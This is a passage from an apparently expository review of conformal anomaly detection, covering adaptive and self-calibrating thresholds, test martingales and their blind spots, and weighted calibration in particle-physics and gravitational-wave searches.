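With k = 5 and single-window calibration, a tenth of the engines had at least a third of their windows flagged. Calibration on whole histories reduced that figure to 8.4%. It made no difference at k = 30, where the original thresholds already met the target. In a separate simulation of machines observed until they failed, Arunkumar and colleagues found that whole-history calibration cut the average share flagged from 9.8% to 3.3%. The looser thresholds also let an attacker trigger unnecessary urgent maintenance without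 detection in 12.3% of healthy windows, up from 7.6%.

### Waiting times between events

Some streams consist of events at irregular times, such as server errors or earthquakes. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CADES, which tests whether a whole sequence of events is unusual. CADES uses the time-rescaling theorem, which applies the idea of the probability integral transform to waiting times.

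Let λ(t) be the expected rate of events at time t, given all earlier events. If the last event happened at time a, the chance of no event before time b is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the integral of λ from a to b. The distribution function of the next event's time is therefore 1 − e^(−Λ). Evaluated at the time the event actually happens, this function is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. If a server receives two requests a minute by day and one every two minutes at night, Λ for a three-minute gap is 6 by day and 1.5 at night, so the chance of a gap at least that long is 0.25% by day and 22% at night.

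CADES learns λ from harmless training sequences with a neural network. It then rescales a sequence and calculates two scores. The first measures how far the events' positions are from an even spread over the rescaled period, and is good at detecting a server that stops sending events halfway through. The second measures how far the waiting times are from an exponential distribution, and is good at detecting events that come too regularly.

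CADES ranks both scores among those of separate calibration sequences instead of taking thresholds from the theoretical distributions, because the learned rate is only approximate. Events that are too evenly spread can make the position score unusually low, so CADES checks both tails of each score and multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four. With a 5% threshold, it therefore flags a sequence only if one of its scores is among the most extreme 1.25% on one side, which requires at least 79 calibration sequences.

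On server logs and earthquake records, CADES kept its average FPR at or below every target from 5% to 50%. Two earlier methods, which used the same sequences to train the model and to calibrate the p-values, far exceeded their targets on the server logs. All three methods met their targets on the earthquake records. At a 5% target, CADES detected 95% to 100% of unusual sequences from three regions, while the earlier methods detected 69% to 100% and 6.5% to 100%. CADES tests a sequence over a fixed period, so an operator who repeats the test as events arrive has to allow for repeated testing.

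### Thresholds that follow the recent alarm rate

If a stream drifts and does not divide into runs, an operator can let the alarms adjust the threshold. Let q be the threshold at step t, and let e be 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. The next threshold is

q + η · (e − α),

where η is a step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005, so one alarm balances nine quiet steps. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the nominal rate in the same way.

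Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, derives the guarantee by adding up the updates. Over T steps, the threshold changes by η times the number of alarms in excess of αT. If the threshold stays within a range of width D, the alarm rate differs from α by at most D/(ηT). With D = 4 and the values above, the alarm rate is within 0.8 percentage points of 10% after 10,000 steps. The guarantee needs no assumption about the scores, which may drift or depend on one another. But it controls the rate of all alarms, true and false, averaged over a long period.

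Another approach gives more weight to calibration scores that resemble current conditions. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, score each reading by the error of a forecast and compute

p = (1 + total weight of past scores at or above the new one) / (1 + total weight of all past scores).

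The method repeatedly adjusts its weights to keep recent p-values close to uniform. For weights fixed in advance, the FPR can exceed α by at most a weighted average of how much the joint distribution changes when the new score is swapped with each past one. This excess is zero if the scores are exchangeable. But the method learns its weights from the same stream, so the bound does not strictly apply.

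On seven collections of time series, with forecasts from the model Chronos, the method's measured false-positive rate differed from the nominal rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for fixed conformal calibration. The researchers used the true labels to choose the cut-offs that gave the best detection, so these figures do not show the error at a target set beforehand. They also observed that the method soon adapts to a lasting anomaly and stops raising alarms, which they regard as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms.

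### How a self-calibrating monitor absorbs a slow fault

Adapting the threshold to a fault can also hide the fault. Atarmla calculates how many extra alarms a fault causes under the update rule above. If the scores jump by δ and stay there, the threshold eventually rises by δ too, and the alarm rate returns to α. Each extra alarm contributes η to the threshold's rise, so the fault causes about δ/η extra alarms in total, however long it lasts.

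If the scores instead rise by c at every step, the threshold has to rise by c per step on average to keep up. This requires η · (alarm rate − α) = c, so

alarm rate = α + c/η.

The alarm rate depends on how fast a fault grows but not on how large it has become. In simulations with α = 10%, η = 0.05 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, a jump of 2 caused exactly 40 extra alarms. A rise of 0.0005 per step kept the alarm rate at 11.0%, although it adds up to ten standard deviations after 20,000 steps. In another simulation, a sudden fault of four standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual fault of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

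These formulas assume this exact update rule and independent noise that can take any value. Monitors that use a sliding window follow them approximately. The formula for gradual faults holds only for c below η(1 − α), which is 0.045 in the simulations. If a fault grows faster than that, the threshold can't rise fast enough to match it, and the alarm rate goes to 100%.

A threshold set to tolerate harmless drift can miss some faults, and a different detector will not always catch them. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-positive rate at or below α for every harmless drift of up to v per step in either direction. If the harmless drift is −v per step and a fault adds 2v per step, the scores rise by v per step. Permitted drift without a fault could produce the same scores, so no method that sees only the scores can flag this case with a probability above α. The same limit applies to any fault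 that adds up to 2v per step, however large its total effect becomes, but only in the worst case. If harmless drift rarely moves against the fault, a detector may still find it.

An operator who expects little harmless drift can catch more gradual faults by adding a second detector that monitors the alarm rate and is calibrated to how much that rate actually varies. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely, so the alarm rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. In the simulations, its standard deviation over 800 steps was 0.40 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for independent alarms. A second detector calibrated to 0.40 caught every gradual fault that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, while one calibrated to 1.06 caught none. Neither raised a false alarm in 40 runs.

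ConfGuard has a related weakness because its reference consists of predictions it has accepted. An attacker who keeps every change within the accepted range can gradually shift the reference. With k = 30, such an attacker made 64% of healthy windows look as if the engine needed urgent maintenance.

### Betting against uniform p-values

A conformal test martingale limits the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. The monitor computes a conformal p-value for each new example, breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the p-values being independent and uniform.

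For example, it can multiply its money by 1.5 − p at each step. A p-value of 0.1 increases the money by 40%, and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. The average multiplier for uniform p-values is 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the money in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. An alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever occurring if the stream stays exchangeable.

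If p-values start to fall between 0 and 0.5, this bet typically turns one unit into 100 in about 21 steps. But it loses about 4% per step while nothing is wrong, so after 1,000 quiet steps it would take about 230 steps to reach 100. Practical versions spread the money over several bets and hold some in reserve. An alarm shows only that the stream is not exchangeable, and a harmless daily cycle could cause that.

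The guarantee requires the game to be exactly fair. Schirmer and colleagues also tested e-valuator, which tracks how much more likely a series of safety signals is in an unsafe run than in a safe one. With the true probabilities, this ratio would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game when the run is safe, but e-valuator has to estimate the probabilities with classifiers. On Mistral's solutions to math problems, its false-alarm rate exceeded targets of 5% and 10%. Another version took the ratio's highest value in each of a set of successful runs and used those values to set the threshold. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the targets.

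Even an exactly fair bet cannot detect a change that leaves the p-values uniform. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs such a change for pairs of numbers x and y that are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.5. The best prediction of y is then x/2. The score is the probability density of y given x, which depends only on the prediction error y − x/2.

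In the simulation, the means change after 10,000 pairs. When both rise to 2, the average prediction error goes from 0 to 1, and the martingale grows to more than 10^255. When the mean of x rises to 20 and that of y to 10, the points before and after the change do not overlap. Because y and x/2 both rise by 10 on average, the prediction errors keep the same distribution, the p-values stay uniform, and the martingale does not grow.

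More generally, this score misses any shift that leaves the variances and correlation unchanged and changes the mean of y by ρσ_y/σ_x times the change in the mean of x. Here ρ is the correlation, and σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations. Predictions of y remain as accurate, so the shift is harmless to someone who only wants those predictions, but it matters if the monitor is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

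Adding a score that measures how far each pair is from the original means would reveal this shift, though other shifts could still go unnoticed. An operator can also run a separate martingale for each score, but must divide the permitted error among them. With five martingales and a total limit of 1%, each needs to reach 500 units instead of 100 to raise an alarm. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open which other scores have such blind spots, and suggests that perfect blind spots may be rare or impossible for flexible models such as neural networks.

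## Searches for rare physical events with a mismatched reference sample

The harmless items in a stream can drift in ways the operator does not foresee. In some physics experiments, however, researchers know from the start that their reference sample differs from the data under test, so they can try to correct for the difference. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) makes this correction for conformal p-values in searches for new particles. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 8.7%, and reweighting the reference events brought it down to 5.0%.

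### Sidebands as the reference sample

Proton collisions often produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Physicists use the jets' energies and directions to calculate the mass of a single particle that could have decayed into both. Among ordinary collisions, called background, higher masses are steadily rarer. A new particle would add a bump in the mass distribution near its own mass.

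Theory alone rarely predicts the background well enough, so physicists estimate it from data. They choose a signal region, the range of masses where they look for a bump, and use the neighbouring ranges, called sidebands, as the reference. A particle whose mass lies in the signal region leaves few events in the sidebands, so nearly all the events there are background.

Araz and Spannowsky used the LHC Olympics data, a public set of simulated collisions that includes a new particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV, about 3,700 times the mass of a proton. Their signal region runs from 3.3 to 3.7 TeV. They trained a classifier to tell signal-region events from sideband events using four properties of the jets, but not the mass that defines the signal region. Events from a new particle occur almost only in the signal region, so the classifier should give them high scores even though they are unlabelled.

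The same training makes background scores differ between the regions, because the properties of ordinary jets change gradually with mass and the classifier learns these changes too. The average background score was 0.283 in the sidebands and 0.292 in the signal region. That shift is small, but a threshold depends on the tail of the score distribution rather than its average.

### The uniformity plot

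A plot of the share of harmless items with a p-value at or below a, for each level a between 0 and 1, shows whether the p-values are valid. If the p-values are uniform, the curve follows the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the detector raises more false alarms than the nominal rate, and where it is below, the detector is conservative.

When Araz and Spannowsky calibrated on the sidebands, the false-positive rate for background events in the signal region was clearly higher than the nominal rate. At a nominal rate of a = 5%, it was 8.7%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. When they calibrated on half of the signal region's own background and tested on the other half, it was 4.5%, slightly below nominal.

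More calibration data from the sidebands did not help. The share stayed at about 8.7% whether they used 100 sideband events or all 380,000.

In a particle search, the error from a mismatched reference sample can look like a discovery. A 5% rule should flag about 3,100 of the roughly 62,000 events in the signal region, with a standard deviation of 54. The number flagged was about 46 standard deviations higher than expected, and physicists conventionally announce a discovery at five. Only 377 of the events came from the new particle, too few to explain the excess.

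The plot requires events known to be background, and real data, unlike the simulation, have no labels to identify them. In a real search, an excess of small p-values could come from the new particle, so physicists would have to make the plot with simulated background or with data from a region where they expect no signal.

The curve can also follow the diagonal overall while the p-values are wrong within groups, which creates false bumps. In a simulated example with six mass ranges, Araz and Spannowsky found that the pooled p-values looked uniform, but their average ran from 0.66 in the lowest range to 0.33 in the highest, instead of 0.5 in each.

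### Weighting the calibration events

The repair uses weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration event gets a weight w equal to the density ratio,

w(x) = density at x in the signal region / density at x in the sidebands,

where x stands for the features that differ between the regions. An event of a kind twice as common in the signal region counts twice as much as one that is equally common in both. If the new event has score s and weight w*, its p-value is

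p = (w* + total weight of calibration events scoring s or higher) / (w* + total weight of all calibration events).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose there are five calibration events:

| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A new event has a score of 8 and a weight of 2. One calibration score is higher, so the ordinary p-value is (1 + 1)/6, or 33%. The weighted p-value is (2 + 2.5)/(2 + 6), or 56%. It is larger because high scores are more common in the signal region than in the sidebands.

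The proof changes one step of the ranking argument. Suppose we see all six events but do not know which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each event has a 1/6 chance of being the new one. Here that chance is proportional to the event's weight. The events that would get a p-value of α or less are the highest-scoring ones, and together they hold at most a share α of the total weight, so the chance that the new event is among them is at most α.

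Nobody knows the density ratio exactly, but a second classifier can estimate it. If this classifier gives an event a probability c of coming from the signal region, the estimated ratio is proportional to c/(1 − c). The constant of proportionality doesn't matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves p unchanged.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Their prediction intervals should have missed the true value 10% of the time, but missed it 17.8% of the time after the data shifted. Weighting reduced the miss rate to 9.2% with the true ratio and 9.0% with an estimated one.

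### What the weights assume

Every kind of harmless event in the signal region must also occur in the sidebands. If one kind does not, its true ratio is infinite and its p-value is 1, so the detector can never flag it. An estimated ratio is usually finite, which can lead to more false positives. If 3% of harmless events are of this kind and outscore the whole sideband sample, a 1% rule with a large calibration set will flag nearly all of them.

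*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the coverage guarantee also requires the estimated ratio to be exact or a good approximation. When Araz and Spannowsky multiplied the true weights by random errors in a simulation, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. But random errors tend to average out, and a classifier that consistently underestimates the ratio for high scores would leave too many false positives.

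Finally, harmless events with the same features must have the same distribution of scores in both regions. Araz and Spannowsky use the score itself as the feature, so this holds automatically. If someone calibrated an AI-text detector on news articles and reweighted them by length to match student essays, the correction would work only if human-written news articles and essays of the same length had the same distribution of scores.

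Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the sample. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which is 36/10, or 3.6, for the five events above. This figure can mislead in anomaly detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that detection depends on how much weight lies in the upper tail of the scores, which limits how small a p-value can be.

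Jin and Candès (2023) showed in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* that when an operator screens many items, the weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that supports the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that the procedure's false discovery rate can then exceed the target.

### How well the repair worked

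With estimated weights, 5.0% of background events in the signal region had p-values at or below 5%, again with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The rate stayed close to 5% for every size of calibration set. The number of events flagged in the signal region fell to 3,116, compared with an expected 3,103.

The repair made the new particle harder to detect. In a test where 1% of the signal region's events came from the particle, the median p-value of the particle's events rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. When 5% of the events came from the particle, it rose from 4.8% to 10.5%.

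One reason is that Araz and Spannowsky estimated the ratio from all events in the signal region, including any from the new particle. If that estimate were perfect, the weighted sideband scores would have the same distribution as all the signal-region scores. The expected share of signal-region events below the 5% level would then be exactly 5%, however many came from a new particle. The close match between 3,116 and 3,103 is therefore weak evidence against a signal, and the data did contain one.

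In practice the weights absorb only part of a signal. When Araz and Spannowsky raised the ratio of signal to background from 0.6% to 1.3%, with only slight signal contamination in the sidebands, the weighted method found the particle at 7.4 standard deviations after correcting for the search of several regions. When six times as much of the signal leaked into the sidebands, the significance fell to 4.9 standard deviations, because signal events there raise the threshold like any other hidden outliers.

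Another option is to estimate the signal region's background by interpolating from the sidebands, as the CATHODE detector does. The ratio then depends on the accuracy of the interpolation instead of on events that may contain the signal.

### The look-elsewhere effect

Physicists usually do not know the mass of the particle they seek, so they search many mass ranges. Each added range raises the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the search, and physicists must correct for this look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, which applies to one place in the search, from the global p-value, which is the chance that background would produce an excess at least as significant anywhere in the search.

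Araz and Spannowsky divided the masses from 2.9 to 4.9 TeV into five windows. They trained a new classifier for each one and used its neighbours as sidebands. They treated the windows as independent, so the correction has the same form as the one for the most extreme of a classifier's classes:

global p = 1 − (1 − local p)⁵.

The standard formula compares the number of high-scoring events with an expectation based on the sidebands. The table gives the highest excess in any window, in standard deviations. A local excess of 1.9 standard deviations has a p-value of 2.9%. The global p-value is 13.5%, or 1.1 standard deviations.

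| Method | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Conformal, unweighted | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Conformal, weighted | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With a perfect estimate of the background, the new particle would have produced an excess of about 2.9 standard deviations. The first two methods also found excesses of about five standard deviations in windows with almost no signal. Correcting for five windows barely changes these results, because the correction assumes that each local p-value is valid.

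For a scan in small overlapping steps, the number of independent tests is unclear. Gross and Vitells proposed a bound for this case in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010). If Z is the local excess in standard deviations, then

P(highest Z ≥ z) ≤ P(Z ≥ z at one place) + N · e^(−(z² − u²)/2),

where N is the average number of times that Z rises through a lower level u during a scan of pure background. Crossings of a low level are common, so a few simulations are enough to estimate N. The exponential factor then extrapolates to the high level z.

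In a simulated scan of 60 windows, Araz and Spannowsky found that N was about 12 at u = 0.5. For an excess of 3.28, the local p-value is 0.05% and the Gross–Vitells bound is about 6%. With only 60 windows, multiplying the local p-value by 60 gives a tighter limit of 3.1%. The Gross–Vitells bound is more useful in a continuous scan, which has no number of windows to multiply by.

The bound assumes that Z behaves like a smooth, normally distributed curve, which conformal validity does not guarantee. Araz and Spannowsky therefore tested their five-window search on 500 simulated datasets without a signal, repeating the training, weighting and calibration for each one. At a nominal rate of 5%, the measured global false-positive rate was 5.6%. With 500 datasets, this is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 8%.

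Repeating the training matters because a flexible classifier searches many places even within one window. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) illustrate this in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* with 25 bins of pure background. An analyst who picks the bin with the largest excess and computes its p-value from the same data is reporting the smallest of 25 p-values. If the bins were independent, that smallest p-value would be at or below 5% in 72% of searches.

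Choosing the bin on one half of the data and testing it on the other half gives valid p-values but makes real signals harder to find. Hein and colleagues also tried rotating selection and testing among five parts of the data, which uses more of it. This reduced the error but did not remove it, because a large chance excess can appear in several parts at once.

It is also unclear how much to count as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues note that a student may count one mass range while the head of an experiment could count hundreds of analyses. Physicists normally correct only for the range in the published analysis and rely on the strict threshold of five standard deviations to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues ask them to state which range they used.

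### Why 150,000 background segments are not enough

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space but also record bursts of noise from equipment and surroundings. *DANTE* (Cirfeta, 2026) describes a search for unfamiliar patterns in data from the two LIGO detectors in the United States. The method turns each 32-second segment into an image, divides the image into 1,369 patches and compares them with a library of reference patterns. A segment's score is the average dissimilarity of its 68 most unusual patches.

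For each detector, Cirfeta set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 150,000 background segments. If these segments were independent and represented future background, the false-positive rate on new data would almost certainly be between 0.9% and 1.1%. But Cirfeta states that the threshold guarantees a 1% rate only in the calibration sample.

One reason is that noise conditions can persist, so neighbouring segments may score alike. If the sample consisted of stretches of 100 segments with identical scores, it would contain as much information as 1,500 independent segments, and the 95% range for the realised rate would widen to roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. Another reason is that, although Cirfeta excluded segments with known problems, unrecognised noise bursts could remain and raise the threshold.

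Upgrades before the fourth observing run also changed the detectors' noise, but DANTE's first library came from the third run. With that library, the search produced 140 candidates from the fourth run. Cirfeta then built a library from 150,000 segments of the fourth run and reset the threshold, and only 53 of the 140 exceeded the new threshold. Even those 53 may be ordinary noise, because Cirfeta had selected all 140 for their extreme scores under the old library.

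Reweighting segments from the third run could not have fixed this if the upgrades introduced new patterns, because the overlap condition would fail. The new library has a different weakness, since it can treat any common pattern as normal. One detector recorded eleven similar candidates over four months, and all fell below the new threshold. They could be harmless noise or a persistent fault, and Cirfeta notes that determining which requires data from other instruments, such as seismometers and magnetometers.

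Even small differences in processing can change how segments are classified. Cirfeta later found that 169 of 10,429 segments in a subsequent catalogue lacked four seconds of surrounding data that the software needed. Restoring those seconds, with the thresholds unchanged, moved 97 segments from "escalate" to "routine" and none the other way. Cirfeta has since rebuilt the library and drawn new calibration segments that exclude those used to build it. It keeps the counts of 140 and 53 in the paper as a record of the first version but no longer presents them as findings about the detectors.
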